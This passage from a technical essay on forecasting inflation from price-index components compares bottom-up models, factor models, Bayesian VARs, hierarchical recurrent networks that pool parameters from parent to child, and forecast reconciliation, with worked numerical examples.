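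The coefficients in the headline equation depend on the component weights. If an update cuts energy's weight from 0.10 to 0.08 in the example, the coefficients become 0.078 and 0.46, while a regression fitted to older data still has 0.085 and 0.45. After a 10-point energy jump, the regression forecasts 0.85 instead of 0.78. A bottom-up forecaster who knows the new weights avoids this error. Brüggemann and Lütkepohl (2011), in *Forecasting Contemporaneous Aggregates with Stochastic Aggregation Weights*, also forecast the weights, which often improved forecasts of North American output and European money growth. In a consumer price index, only the January updates would need such a forecast.

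The effect of changing correlations is harder to see. If two components usually move together, omitting one does little harm to the forecast because the other carries much of the same information. If they then stop moving together, the omission makes the forecast worse. In the euro-area data that Hendry and Hubrich used, the correlation between changes in processed and unprocessed food prices switched from positive to slightly negative when they extended the sample from January 1998 to December 2001, as did the correlation between changes in energy and services prices.

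Sudden shifts in average inflation affect both kinds of model. Hendry and Hubrich (2011), in *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate*, find that a shift at the time of the forecast reduces accuracy but does not change which method is better. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, consider a shift one period earlier. The latest data then already reflect the shift, and the two models apply different coefficients to those data. Either model may forecast worse, depending on how persistence in the components compares with persistence in the headline.

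So the case for letting series inform one another depends on keeping the number of freely estimated coefficients small, which researchers do in four main ways.

### Selecting a few components

The simplest approach is to keep the headline's own past in the equation and add only the components that improve the forecast. The past of an omitted component still affects the forecast through the headline, in proportion to its share, and the forecaster assumes only that it has no further effect. In the energy example, a model with the headline and energy loses nothing by leaving out the other components.

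Hendry and Hubrich split euro-area prices into unprocessed food, processed food, industrial goods, energy and services. They chose some subsets by hand and also used a computer program that started from a model with all the lags and cut it down. Lütkepohl's version estimates the equation, deletes the variable with the smallest t-ratio, and repeats until every remaining t-ratio exceeds 1.96.

Such a search is fairly safe with five candidates, but if 59 candidates had no real effect, a 5% test would be expected to admit about three of them by chance, and the forecaster would then use their coefficients. Predictors may also be useful only in some periods. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) used the finest level of detail, the individual price quotes behind the UK index, and found that the extra information improved headline forecasts only when inflation was high and volatile.

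Here information passes from the components to the headline. Hendry and Hubrich also estimated VARs in which information passes the other way as well, because the component equations include past values of the headline. They judged that this seemed to improve the bottom-up forecast.

### Extracting common factors

A factor model summarises many series by a few unobserved ones. With a single factor $F_t$, the change in item $i$ is

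$$x_{i,t}=\lambda_iF_t+e_{i,t}$$

where the loading $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the item responds to the factor and $e_{i,t}$ is the item's own movement. The forecaster estimates $F_t$ as a weighted average of the items that captures as much of their shared movement as possible, and then forecasts the headline from its own past and the factor's:

$$y_{t+1}=\alpha+\phi\,y_t+\theta F_t+u_{t+1}$$

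That equation has three coefficients, whether the index has 59 items or 160. *Underlying Core Inflation with Multiple Regimes* (2024) notes that economists who use factors to measure underlying inflation, as the Bank of Canada does for its CPI-common measure, typically assume a single factor.

Averaging makes the headline smoother than its components, and it also explains why a factor can be valuable. Suppose a factor accounts for 10% of the variance of each of 59 equally weighted items, and the rest of each item's movement is independent. The factor then accounts for 87% of the variance of the total, although a forecaster studying one item would barely notice it.

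However, the movements that items share do not always drive the next change in the headline. Researchers usually standardise the series before extracting a factor, so an item's influence on the factor depends on how closely it moves with the other items, not on how much households spend on it. In the energy example, a jump confined to energy would go mostly into $e_{i,t}$, and the factor would not reflect it until other prices began to respond. Hendry and Hubrich note from earlier research that adding more series can also make the estimated factor worse. They had only five components, too few for the usual averaging method to recover the factor reliably even in a long sample, so they estimated it by maximum likelihood.

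This approach uses the items to estimate the factor, and the factor to forecast the headline index. If the forecaster also puts the factor into the items' own equations, news about one item can change the forecast for another, so an unexpected rise in restaurant prices can alter the forecast for furniture.

### Grouping items that behave alike

Espasa and Mayo-Burgos think it wasteful to assume that every item responds to the same factor. They look for groups of items that share a factor, estimate it from those items alone, and use it to forecast only those items. They applied the procedure to 160 components of the US index, 79 of the euro area index and 70 of the UK index.

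They first look for prices that share a trend. Two prices share a trend (economists call them cointegrated) if both wander over time but some combination of them does not, so that any gap between them eventually closes. They cannot test one joint model of all 160 series with the available data, so they test each of the 12,720 pairs and find the largest set in which every pair passes. They then drop items whose link to the set's average is unstable in shorter samples, add outside items that share the trend, and check stability again.

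Among the items left over, they look for the largest set whose monthly changes share a pattern of persistence. For example, if the predictable part of one item's change is always twice that of another, then the first change minus twice the second is unpredictable, and the same signal can be used to forecast both. They combine the items in neither set into an aggregate and forecast it as one series.

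| | Share a trend: items (weight) | Share persistence: items (weight) | Remainder: items (weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 30 (7.7%) | 44 (62.5%) | 86 (29.8%) |
| Euro area | 26 (39.5%) | 23 (22.1%) | 30 (38.4%) |
| UK | 26 (39.3%) | 19 (30.4%) | 25 (30.3%) |

Each item in the first two groups gets its own equation. If an item shares a trend with its group, the equation includes a term that pulls its price back toward the group's average. For example, if the price is 2% above its usual level relative to that average and the coefficient on the gap is −0.1, the term lowers the forecast of next month's price growth by 0.2 percentage points. If an item shares persistence, its equation includes the common signal instead. The forecaster adds up the item forecasts and the forecast of the remainder to get the headline forecast.

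The groups combine items from different branches of the official tree. The 30 US items with a common trend include food, energy, manufactured goods and services, so items in distant branches inform one another. This information affects the headline only when the items are added up. *Forecasting UK Consumer Price Inflation with RaGNAR* (2025) takes such links to an extreme by connecting UK item series through randomly generated networks. All of its models missed the start of the rise in inflation in mid-2021.

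Shared trends do not always matter for the headline. *Forecasting an aggregate of cointegrated disaggregates* (Clark, 2000) derives the conditions under which a forecaster can ignore them and a test for those conditions. One requirement is that the corrections back to the shared trend cancel in the total. If bread is too expensive relative to rolls, and the gap closes with falling bread prices lowering the headline by as much as rising roll prices raise it, the headline does not move.

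The procedure's weakest point is its short sample. Espasa and Mayo-Burgos chose their US groups using 60 months of data, from January 1999 to December 2003. Two unrelated prices can easily drift together for five years. The checks on shorter samples screen out some coincidences but cannot show that a relation will last beyond the data.

### Shrinking the coefficients of a Bayesian VAR

A Bayesian VAR keeps all the variables but limits how far each coefficient can stray. The forecaster combines the data with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which coefficient values are plausible before the data are seen. Chalmovianský and colleagues used the most common choice, the Minnesota prior. It centres each series on a random walk, in which the best forecast of next month's price level is this month's level, and centres the effects of other series on zero.

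Consider one coefficient on its own, with a prior centred on zero. If least squares gives an estimate $b$ with standard error $s$, and the prior has standard deviation $\lambda$, the Bayesian estimate is

$$\tilde b=b\times\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda^2+s^2}$$

At $\lambda=0$ the data have no influence, and as $\lambda$ grows the estimate approaches least squares. Chalmovianský and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1/22, or about 0.045. Leaving aside adjustments for the units of each series, an estimated effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05 would shrink to 0.023, while the same effect with a standard error of 0.01 would shrink only to 0.048. The prior therefore mainly suppresses imprecisely estimated effects. They also chose a tight value for a second setting, which pulls the whole model toward one written in monthly changes instead of price levels.

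The component model of Chalmovianský and colleagues had 14 variables: five price components and nine outside predictors. With 13 lags and a constant, each equation had 183 coefficients, but the earliest estimates used only about 100 months of data, too few for least squares to have a unique solution. The prior makes estimation possible, but the forecasts then depend heavily on how tight it is. The researchers chose their settings from a search and long in-house experience, and report that re-optimising them at every update gave very similar forecasts.

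The coefficients have a probability distribution, so the forecasts do too. As *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains, this predictive distribution averages over uncertainty about the parameters, so a central bank gets a range of outcomes as well as a single number.

In the component model, the five components help forecast one another, and the headline forecast is the weighted sum of their forecasts. The rival headline model also included energy prices, so it used the upward link from component to headline that Hendry and Hubrich recommend. Neither model's prior used the tree. The Minnesota prior treats the effects of services and unprocessed food on processed food the same way, although the two food indices are closely related. A forecaster who believes that related series behave alike can build the tree into the prior by centring a child's parameters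 on its parent's.

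## The case for tying a component's model to its parent's

A forecaster ties a component's model to its parent's by using the parent's model to guide the component's, such as using the model for bread to guide the model for white bread. The forecast for white bread depends only on white bread's own past prices, as with separate models.

Bread's longer and steadier history helps only to estimate the coefficients, so a jump in bread prices this month does not change the white bread forecast unless white bread prices jump too. In a VAR, by contrast, a jump in oil prices this month changes this month's forecast for air fares.

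### From separate models to one model for all

Statisticians describe the choice as how much to pool the data. With no pooling, each series has its own parameters, estimated from its own history. With complete pooling, all series share one set of parameters. With partial pooling, each series keeps its own parameters, but the forecaster pulls the estimates toward a common value.

*Multilevel linear models*, a chapter of Gelman and Hill's 2007 textbook, illustrates the range from complete pooling to no pooling with 919 radon measurements from houses in 85 Minnesota counties. Lac Qui Parle County had the highest average, but only two of the houses were there. Complete pooling would give every county the statewide average, although the researchers wanted to find the counties with high radon. No pooling would estimate Lac Qui Parle's level from its two readings alone. On the logarithmic scale,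 the standard deviation was about 0.76 among houses within a county and about 0.33 among county averages, so the statewide distribution provides about as much information as five measurements in a county. Partial pooling therefore gives Lac Qui Parle's own readings a little over a quarter of the weight. The chapter calls complete pooling a hard constraint on the parameters and partial pooling a soft one.

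Partial pooling moves an estimate further when the estimate is less certain. In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2008) credit James and Stein (1960) and Efron and Morris (1975) with showing that partially pooled estimates can have a lower mean squared error than separate ones.

For price indices, Barkan and colleagues tried the simplest form of complete pooling, fitting one small neural network to all 424 US indices, mainly as a comparison. *Incorporating Prior Knowledge of Latent Group Structure in Panel Data Models* (2022) pools completely, but only within groups. It uses a Phillips curve in which each index's next change depends on its last three changes, and all the indices in a group share the same constant, coefficients and error variance. The data are 156 US indices that have no children. Parents were removed because they are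 made from their children, so the two may be highly correlated and would readily form a group for that reason alone.

Complete pooling has returned with foundation models, large networks trained once on many kinds of data and then applied to new series without refitting. *Chronos-2* (2026) uses one to forecast 110 components of the German index. A large network can forecast rents and lettuce quite differently because it can respond to the different patterns in their recent histories, whereas a nine-parameter network shared by all series has to treat them much alike. *Chronos-2* also pools as a VAR does, by jointly forecasting the items in a broad group, such as food and non-alcoholic beverages.

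### Pooling a single coefficient

The AR(1) shows how partial pooling works. Let $x_t$ be a child's monthly change, measured as a deviation from its average, with $x_{t+1}=\phi x_t+\varepsilon_{t+1}$ and error variance $\sigma^2$. Least squares gives an estimate $\hat\phi$ whose sampling variance is $\sigma^2/\sum x_t^2$. Precision is one divided by the variance, so the precision of the child's own estimate is

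$$h=\frac{\sum_t x_t^2}{\sigma^2}\approx\frac{T}{1-\phi^2}$$

where $T$ is the number of months. When $\phi$ is small, $h$ is close to $T$, and each month of data adds about one unit of precision.

The prior is a normal distribution centred on the parent's coefficient $\phi_P$, with precision $q$. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior and taking logs gives, apart from a constant,

$$-\tfrac12 h(\phi-\hat\phi)^2-\tfrac12 q(\phi-\phi_P)^2$$

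Setting the derivative with respect to $\phi$ to zero gives the pooled estimate:

$$\tilde\phi=\frac{h\hat\phi+q\phi_P}{h+q}$$

The child's coefficient is an average of the child's own estimate and the parent's value, weighted by their precisions. With $q=0$ there is no pooling, and as $q$ grows the child's coefficient approaches the parent's.

Suppose the child's own estimate is 0.10, the parent's coefficient is 0.50, and the prior precision is $e^2=7.39$, which gives the prior the same weight as 7.4 months of data. With 120 months of data, the pooled estimate is $(120\times0.10+7.39\times0.50)/127.39=0.123$. With 12 months, it is $(12\times0.10+7.39\times0.50)/19.39=0.252$. The prior therefore has a large effect for an index that is a year old and a small one for an index that is ten years old. For an index that the agency introduced last month, the estimate is the parent's 0.50.

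Pooling reduces the noise in the estimate but biases it if the child truly differs from the parent. If the true difference is $d$, the expected squared error of the pooled estimate is $(h+q^2d^2)/(h+q)^2$, against $1/h$ for the child's own. The pooled estimate is the better one when

$$d^2<\frac{2}{q}+\frac{1}{h}$$

With 57 months of data and $q=7.39$, the child's coefficient can differ from the parent's by up to 0.54 before pooling does harm. A loose link is therefore fairly safe, but it improves the forecast little. Estimating $\phi$ without pooling adds about 1.8% to the unavoidable error variance. Even if child and parent had identical coefficients, pooling would reduce that to 1.4%, which lowers the RMSE by 0.2%.

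The gain is larger when each parameter is estimated from only a few readings, as seasonal averages are. With 57 months of data, there are 4.75 readings for each of the twelve averages, so estimating them raises the RMSE by about 10%, a little less than the 13% given by the rough general formula for least squares. Suppose lettuce's seasonal averages typically differ from those of fresh vegetables by 0.3 of the standard deviation of lettuce's monthly noise, and the forecaster knows the fresh vegetable pattern well. With the noise variance set to 1, each of lettuce's own averages has a precision of 4.75, and the prior has a precision of $1/0.3^2=11.1$. The parent's pattern then gets 70% of the weight, and estimating lettuce's pattern raises the RMSE by about 3% instead of 10%.

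### Whether the parent is the right target

The radon researchers pulled each county's estimate toward the average county and estimated the spread between counties from the data. A parent index does not behave like its average component, because much of the components' independent noise cancels in the total. If a shared factor with a persistence of 0.6 accounts for 10% of the variance of each of 59 equally weighted items, and the rest is unpredictable noise, the best AR(1) coefficient is 0.06 for each item but 0.52 for the parent. With 57 months of data and a precision of 7.39, the link would on average move an item's coefficient from 0.06 to 0.11. The pooled estimate would still be slightly more accurate than the item's own, but zero would have been a better target than the parent. Barkan and colleagues' data show a similar pattern, with last month's change a much better predictor of this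 month's for the headline than for the typical component.

Siblings would make a more natural group for pooling. Suppose the separately estimated coefficients of twenty vegetables have a variance of 0.030. With 57 months of data each, sampling noise accounts for about 0.0175 of that, which leaves 0.0125 for true differences. This corresponds to a prior precision of 80, so the siblings' average should get 58% of the weight, five times what the parent gets with a prior precision of 7.39. The data determine the strength of the pooling, so the forecaster does not have to choose it.

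The parent has practical advantages, though. It usually has a longer history and a smaller sampling error than any child, it needs only one extra model, and its data already combine those of the siblings. But its data also include the child's. If tomatoes made up nine tenths of their parent index, the parent's coefficient would mostly reflect tomatoes, and pooling would count the tomato data twice. The formula for $\tilde\phi$ assumes that the parent's and child's estimates are independent, so it overstates how much information such a parent adds.

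### One recurrent unit per index

The hierarchical recurrent neural network (HRNN) applies partial pooling to a small neural network rather than to an AR(1). Barkan, Caspi and colleagues set out the model in *Predicting Disaggregated CPI Inflation Components via Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), an early version of their 2023 paper in the *International Journal of Forecasting*.

A recurrent network processes a series one month at a time and feeds its output for each month back in with the next month's reading. Barkan and colleagues give every index its own gated recurrent unit (GRU), a type of network with few parameters. Let $x_t$ be this month's change and $o_{t-1}$ the unit's previous output. With $S(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the unit computes

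$$z_t=S(u_zx_t+w_zo_{t-1}+b_z)$$
$$r_t=S(u_rx_t+w_ro_{t-1}+b_r)$$
$$v_t=\tanh(u_vx_t+w_v\,r_t\,o_{t-1}+b_v)$$
$$o_t=z_tv_t+(1-z_t)\,o_{t-1}$$

The output $o_t$, the forecast of next month's change, is a weighted average of a candidate value $v_t$ and the previous output. The update gate $z_t$ sets the weights, and the reset gate $r_t$ sets how much the previous output affects the candidate. Training has to estimate nine parameters, the $u$, $w$ and $b$ values.

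The last equation has the same form as Stock and Watson's trend estimate, but its weight can change every month, whereas the weight in their model with constant shocks is fixed. For example, let $u_z=2$, $w_z=0$ and $b_z=-1.5$. The candidate gets 18% of the weight after a month with no price change and 62% after a change of 1. Such a unit largely ignores small movements and responds to large increases, which an AR(1) cannot do.

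The equations as printed keep the output between −1 and 1, the range of the hyperbolic tangent. Some monthly changes in Barkan and colleagues' data exceed 10%, so the unit could match them only if the forecaster rescaled the data or added a layer to stretch the output.

Drawing one GRU's parameters toward another's makes most sense when the series are on a common scale, because the parameters depend on the size of the inputs. If lettuce prices swing ten times as much as the headline and both enter in percent, the same nine parameters produce different behaviour, because large inputs push the gates and the candidate to their limits. An AR(1) coefficient does not have this problem. It has no units, so 0.3 means the same for rents and for lettuce.

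### How the HRNN links parent and child

Barkan and colleagues assume that each unit's forecast errors are normally distributed. If $\theta_n$ is the list of parameters for index $n$, $g(\theta_n,X^n_{t-1})$ is the unit's forecast from the index's history up to month $t-1$, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the error variance, the likelihood of the whole series is

$$p(X^n\mid\theta_n)=\prod_t \mathcal N\!\left(x^n_t;\ g(\theta_n,X^n_{t-1}),\ \sigma_n^2\right)$$

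Taken alone, this would amount to choosing the parameters that minimise the squared forecast errors. The hierarchy enters through a prior that centres each child's parameters on those of its parent $\pi_n$:

$$p(\theta_n\mid\theta_{\pi_n})=\mathcal N\!\left(\theta_n;\ \theta_{\pi_n},\ q_n^{-1}\mathbf I\right)$$

The identity matrix $\mathbf I$ gives all of a unit's parameters the same prior precision $q_n$ and makes them independent in the prior. The headline has no parent, so its parameters have a prior with mean zero and variance one. A unit whose parameters are all zero forecasts zero inflation whatever its input, so this prior pulls the headline's forecast weakly toward zero.

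The precision depends on how closely the child and the parent have moved together:

$$q_n=e^{\alpha+C_n}$$

Here $C_n$ is the correlation between the two series, and $\alpha$ is a setting that applies to the whole tree. Barkan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.5 by cross-validation, which means trying several values and comparing forecasts on data held back from fitting. Since a correlation lies between −1 and 1, the precision must lie between $e^{0.5}=1.65$ and $e^{2.5}=12.2$. The table shows how much weight each precision would give the parent if the parameter were an AR(1) coefficient.

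| Correlation with parent | Precision | Parent's weight, 12 months of data | 57 months | 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.65 | 12% | 3% | 1% |
| 0 | 4.48 | 27% | 7% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 38% | 11% | 6% |
| 1 | 12.18 | 50% | 18% | 9% |

The precision that links a child to its parent never reaches zero. It is 1.65 even for a child that always moves against its parent, and more than a third of the maximum for a child unrelated to its parent. Setting $q_n=0$ everywhere turns the HRNN into a set of separate GRUs, but no value of $\alpha$ can unlink one unsuitable child while keeping the others linked.

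The correlation also measures whether two series move together in the same month, while the parameters that the prior shares describe how a series' past relates to its future. Children A and B from the earlier example have coefficients of 0.8 and 0, and each has a correlation of 0.71 with their parent. Each therefore gets a precision of 9.1, although the parent's coefficient of 0.4 is equally wrong for both.

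The AR(1) figures probably understate how much the prior matters in a GRU, because the data only weakly constrain some of the nine parameters. The reset gate, for example, affects the forecast only through $w_v$, the coefficient on the previous output in the candidate. If $w_v$ is close to zero, any values for the reset gate's three parameters fit about equally well, and the prior sets them almost entirely. Barkan and colleagues argue that the prior is better than the usual safeguards against overfitting. A separate GRU needs methods such as early stopping, and in their illustrations its forecasts were flatter than the HRNN's.

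The link to the parent's model does not cover seasonal patterns, where pooling might help most. The versions that Barkan and colleagues tested use data from the last one to four months, so a unit's inputs do not include the same month a year earlier.

Combining the likelihood and the prior gives the posterior distribution of all the parameters. Its logarithm is, apart from a constant,

$$-\sum_n\frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2}\sum_t\left(x^n_t-g(\theta_n,X^n_{t-1})\right)^2-\sum_n\frac{q_n}{2}\left\lVert\theta_n-\theta_{\pi_n}\right\rVert^2$$

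where, for the headline, $\theta_{\pi_n}$ is zero and $q_n$ is one. The first sum penalises forecast errors, and the second penalises the distance between each child's parameters and its parent's. Training searches for the parameters that maximise the whole expression, by moving them repeatedly in the direction that increases it. The result is one best set of parameters and not a distribution over them. The HRNN therefore gives a central bank a single forecast, without the range that a Bayesian VAR produces by averaging over uncertain parameters.

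### Which way the information travels

Barkan and colleagues describe information as passing from higher levels to lower ones. The printed objective, however, would also move it upward. This follows from differentiating the objective with respect to the parameters of a parent $p$, a step that their paper does not write out:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_p^2}\sum_t\left(x^p_t-g\right)\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta_p}\;-\;q_p\left(\theta_p-\theta_{\pi_p}\right)\;+\;\sum_{c}q_c\left(\theta_c-\theta_p\right)$$

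The last sum runs over the parent's children. It appears because $\theta_p$ is the centre of each child's prior, so moving the parent toward its children also raises the posterior. For an AR(1) coefficient, the parent's value at the maximum is an average of its own estimate, its parent's value and its children's values:

$$\phi_p=\frac{h_p\hat\phi_p+q_p\phi_{\pi_p}+\sum_cq_c\phi_c}{h_p+q_p+\sum_cq_c}$$

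In this example, a parent at the top of its tree has a separate estimate of 0.50 from 120 months of data, and we ignore its own prior. Each of its four children has an estimate of 0.10 from 120 months and a prior precision of 7.39.

| | Parent's coefficient | Each child's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| Parent first, then children | 0.500 | 0.123 |
| All at once | 0.425 | 0.119 |

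Maximising everything at once changes the children little but the parent a lot. The headline would change even more, because its 34 children in Barkan and colleagues' tree, at a precision of 7.39 each, would have a combined weight of 251, more than the 212 months in the headline's training data.

Yet their paper says that the HRNN is "identical to a single GRU unit" for the headline, and that the headline cannot benefit from the links. Both statements can be true only if each parent's model is fixed before its children's models are trained. Slides that co-author Jonathan Benchimol presented at a Bank of England conference confirm this. Benchimol, Barkan and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting CPI Inflation Components with Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Network*, write that "GRUs are trained from top to bottom" and that constraints pass from the parent node down to the child. Vilenko, who reran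 the HRNN on US, Canadian and Norwegian data, reports headline results identical to those of a separate GRU in all three countries, as top-down training would produce.

In practice, then, training starts by fitting the headline alone. Each level-1 index is next fitted to its own history, with a penalty for straying from the headline's finished parameters, and so on down the tree. Each step maximises

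$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2}\sum_t\left(x^n_t-g(\theta_n,X^n_{t-1})\right)^2-\frac{q_n}{2}\left\lVert\theta_n-\hat\theta_{\pi_n}\right\rVert^2$$

where $\hat\theta_{\pi_n}$ no longer changes. The result generally differs from the maximum of the joint posterior.

Top-down training keeps noisy child series from affecting their parents' estimates, which is sensible if averaging gives a parent different dynamics. It also limits how far information spreads through the hierarchy. With 57 months of data at each level and a precision of 7.39, an AR(1) coefficient takes 11% of its value from the parent and 1.3% from the grandparent. The headline index, seven levels above white bread, has practically no effect on white bread's coefficient. Information passes between siblings only through the parent index, which contains all of their prices.

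### Adding a pull from children to parents

Vilenko's bidirectional model, BiHRNN, restores the upward link on purpose. Vilenko argues that detailed indices contain patterns and anomalies that can improve forecasts at higher levels. The model replaces the prior with a loss function of three parts, which training minimises for each index:

$$\frac1N\sum_t\left(x_t-\hat x_t\right)^2+\lambda_1\left\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{parent}}\right\rVert^2+\lambda_2\sum_{i}w_i\left\lVert\theta-\theta_i\right\rVert^2$$

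$N$ is the number of observations and $\hat x_t$ is the forecast. The second term penalises distance from the parent's parameters, and the third penalises distance from the parameters of each child $i$, weighted by $w_i$. A larger $\lambda_1$ strengthens the parent's influence, and a larger $\lambda_2$ strengthens the children's. Vilenko set both with an automated search.

Vilenko trains in two rounds. The first round trains an HRNN, or a similar base model, and saves its parameters. The second trains a new unit for each index, with the saved parameters frozen and used as $\theta_{\text{parent}}$ and $\theta_i$. Freezing them avoids having many units adjust to one another at once, and Vilenko adds that it gives short or volatile series a stable anchor.

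Information also moves up only one level. Bread's final parameters depend on white bread's saved parameters, but bakery products' final parameters depend on bread's saved parameters. These come from the first round, in which information moves only downward. White bread's history therefore affects bread's model but no model above it.

Replacing the posterior with this loss changes how pooling works. For an AR(1) coefficient, the loss is smallest at

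$$\frac{V\hat\phi+\lambda_1\phi_{\text{parent}}+\lambda_2\sum_iw_i\phi_i}{V+\lambda_1+\lambda_2\sum_iw_i}$$

where $V$ is the average of $x_t^2$. The number of months has dropped out, because the loss averages the squared errors and the HRNN's objective adds them up. An index with 12 months of data would be pulled no harder toward its parent than one with 120, whereas in ordinary partial pooling a short series gets the most help.

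The parent's weight also depends on the units of the series. In Vilenko's Canadian data, the standard deviation of monthly changes is 1.11 at level 1 and 2.93 at level 5, so $V$ is about 1.2 and 8.6, respectively. With $\lambda_1=0.5$ and no pull from children, the parent would get 29% of the weight at level 1 and 6% at level 5, so the volatile items would get the least guidance. The HRNN's objective avoids this by dividing the squared errors by their variance. In BiHRNN, rescaling every series to the same variance before training would solve the same problem, but it would not restore the effect of a series' length.

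The child weights raise a similar question, because the three countries' data define them differently. The US weights run from 0 to 100 and give each index's share of the headline index. The Norwegian weights do the same on a scale from 0 to 1,000, while the Canadian weights run from 0 to 1 and give each index's share of its parent. Without rescaling, the US weights would make the upward pull much weaker low in the tree, because the children of food at home would have a combined weight of about 8 and those of bakery products 0.7. Canada's weights were missing for some years, so Vilenko estimated them by regressing each parent index on its children.

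At the top of the US tree, the headline's children include "all items less food" and eight other near-copies of the headline. The headline already contains much of the information these children pass up to it. Vilenko concluded from the results that the headline is best forecast from its own data alone, but reported gains for the components, as Barkan and colleagues do for the HRNN.

### Linked parameters, separate forecasts

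Once training ends, each unit in both models forecasts without input from any other unit, including its parent's. To forecast next month, Barkan and colleagues feed an index's past changes through its unit. For later months, they feed each forecast back in as if it were data, as with the AR(1). The unit for gasoline may therefore predict a rise even if the unit for energy predicts a sharp fall.

Feeding forecasts back into a GRU introduces another error, because the average output of a nonlinear function generally differs from its output at the average input. In the gate example above, a forecast of 0.5 could mean an even chance of 0 or 1, but the unit's output is calculated as if the value were certain to be 0.5.

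Neither training objective includes the adding-up rule, so the forecasts need not be coherent. If 57 months of data gave children A and B estimates equal to their true coefficients of 0.8 and 0, linking would change A's coefficient to 0.78 and B's to 0.055, and leave the parent's at 0.4. If A's deviation this month is 1 and B's is 0, the children's weighted forecasts then add up to 0.39, while the parent's forecast is 0.20. Without the link, the children's weighted forecasts would add up to 0.40, and the parent's forecast would still be 0.20.

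A stronger link would close the gap in a linear model. If every series shared one AR(1) coefficient and one constant, the weighted child forecasts would add up to the parent's, apart from a small error from using log changes. In a GRU, even identical parameters would not be enough, because the model is nonlinear. Suppose each unit forecast the hyperbolic tangent of this month's change. If one of two equally weighted children rises by 2 and the other does not change, their forecasts average 0.48. The parent rises by 1, so its forecast is 0.76.

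The penalties in BiHRNN make the parameters of parent and child models similar. They don't require the children's forecasts to add up to the parent's, although Vilenko describes them as enforcing hierarchical consistency. To get consistent forecasts from either model, a forecaster has to replace the parents' forecasts with sums of the children's, or adjust all the forecasts afterwards.

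## The case for forecasting separately and then reconciling

A forecaster can get component forecasts that add up to the headline without building the adding-up rule into any model. They first forecast every index by whatever method suits it, then adjust these base forecasts just enough to make them coherent. Statisticians call the second step reconciliation.

Reconciliation began in national accounting. Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026), in *Hierarchical forecasting*, trace it to work by Stone, Champernowne and Meade in 1942 on estimates that should have agreed with one another but did not. They note that, unlike national accountants, who never learn the true values, forecasters soon learn the outcome and can check whether the adjustment helped.

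Nespoli, Biswas and Medici (2025), in *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation*, give two reasons to reconcile. Incoherent forecasts may be useless to the person who needs them, and the constraint is true information that can lower forecast errors.

Reconciliation needs only the base forecasts and, for some methods, a record of past errors. The headline forecast could come from a survey, the energy forecast from a commodity price model and the rent forecast from an AR(1). *Forecast Reconciliation in R* (Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues, 2026) describes software that takes the forecasts and errors as plain tables of numbers, so any program can produce them.

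### The summing matrix

Suppose energy makes up 10% of the index and everything else 90%. The base forecasts for next month are a rise of 0.30% in the headline, 2.0% in energy and 0.20% in the rest. Energy then contributes 0.20 points and the rest 0.18. These add up to 0.38, which is 0.08 points more than the headline forecast, so the forecasts are not coherent.

Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series*, write the adding-up rule as $\mathbf y=\mathbf S\mathbf b$, where $\mathbf b$ holds the bottom-level series, $\mathbf y$ holds all the series, and $\mathbf S$ is the summing matrix. In contributions, the example becomes

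$$\begin{pmatrix}y_H\\y_E\\y_R\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}y_E\\y_R\end{pmatrix}$$

with $H$ for headline, $E$ for energy and $R$ for the rest. With 59 items and a total, $\mathbf S$ has 60 rows and 59 columns. The matrix need not consist of ones and zeros, so a forecaster who prefers inflation rates can put the shares 0.10 and 0.90 in the top row.

If $\hat{\mathbf y}$ is the list of base forecasts, every linear method produces its coherent forecasts as

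$$\tilde{\mathbf y}=\mathbf S\mathbf G\hat{\mathbf y}$$

The matrix $\mathbf G$ turns all the base forecasts into a new set of bottom-level forecasts, and $\mathbf S$ adds these up. The methods differ only in $\mathbf G$. In a bottom-up forecast, $\mathbf G$ selects only the bottom-level forecasts, which gives a headline forecast of 0.38.

### Allocating the headline from the top down

A top-down forecaster keeps the headline forecast of 0.30 and divides it among the components, so one column of $\mathbf G$ contains proportions that sum to one and the other columns are zero. Only the proportions need estimating. *Forecasting hierarchies*, a textbook chapter on business forecasting, lists three sources for them: the whole history, the most recent data, and separate forecasts of the components.

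This choice is awkward for price indices. Splitting the headline's 0.30 by share gives energy 0.03 and the rest 0.27, which means forecasting 0.30% inflation for everything. Splitting it in proportion to the forecast contributions gives 0.158 and 0.142, or 1.58% inflation for energy and 0.16% for the rest. But this method can fail when contributions have opposite signs. If the forecasts were −0.20 for energy, 0.18 for the rest and 0.10 for the headline, the proportions would be 10 and −9, and a forecast 2% fall in energy prices would become a 10% rise. Splitting the forecast level of the headline in proportion to the components' forecast cost weights avoids this, since cost weights are always positive. In the original example, it lowers both inflation forecasts by about 0.08 points, to 1.92% and 0.12%.

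Hyndman and colleagues object to top-down methods on other grounds. They require that base forecasts that are right on average should stay right on average, which holds if

$$\mathbf S\mathbf G\mathbf S=\mathbf S$$

This means that forecasts which already add up pass through unchanged. No fixed set of proportions satisfies this condition, because a top-down method replaces even coherent component forecasts with its own split. *Forecasting hierarchies* shows the practical drawback with three simulated products, one with a trend, one with a seasonal pattern and one with neither. Both patterns were weak in the total, so the top-down forecasts for all three products were flat lines.

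### Least squares

Hyndman and colleagues propose using the forecasts at every level. They treat the base forecasts as noisy readings of coherent averages and estimate those averages by regression:

$$\hat{\mathbf y}=\mathbf S\boldsymbol\beta+\boldsymbol\varepsilon,\qquad \tilde{\mathbf y}=\mathbf S(\mathbf S'\mathbf S)^{-1}\mathbf S'\hat{\mathbf y}$$

Here $\boldsymbol\beta$ is the list of expected values at the bottom level. Of all coherent sets of forecasts, the solution is the one with the smallest sum of squared changes from the base forecasts. For a parent with two children it is

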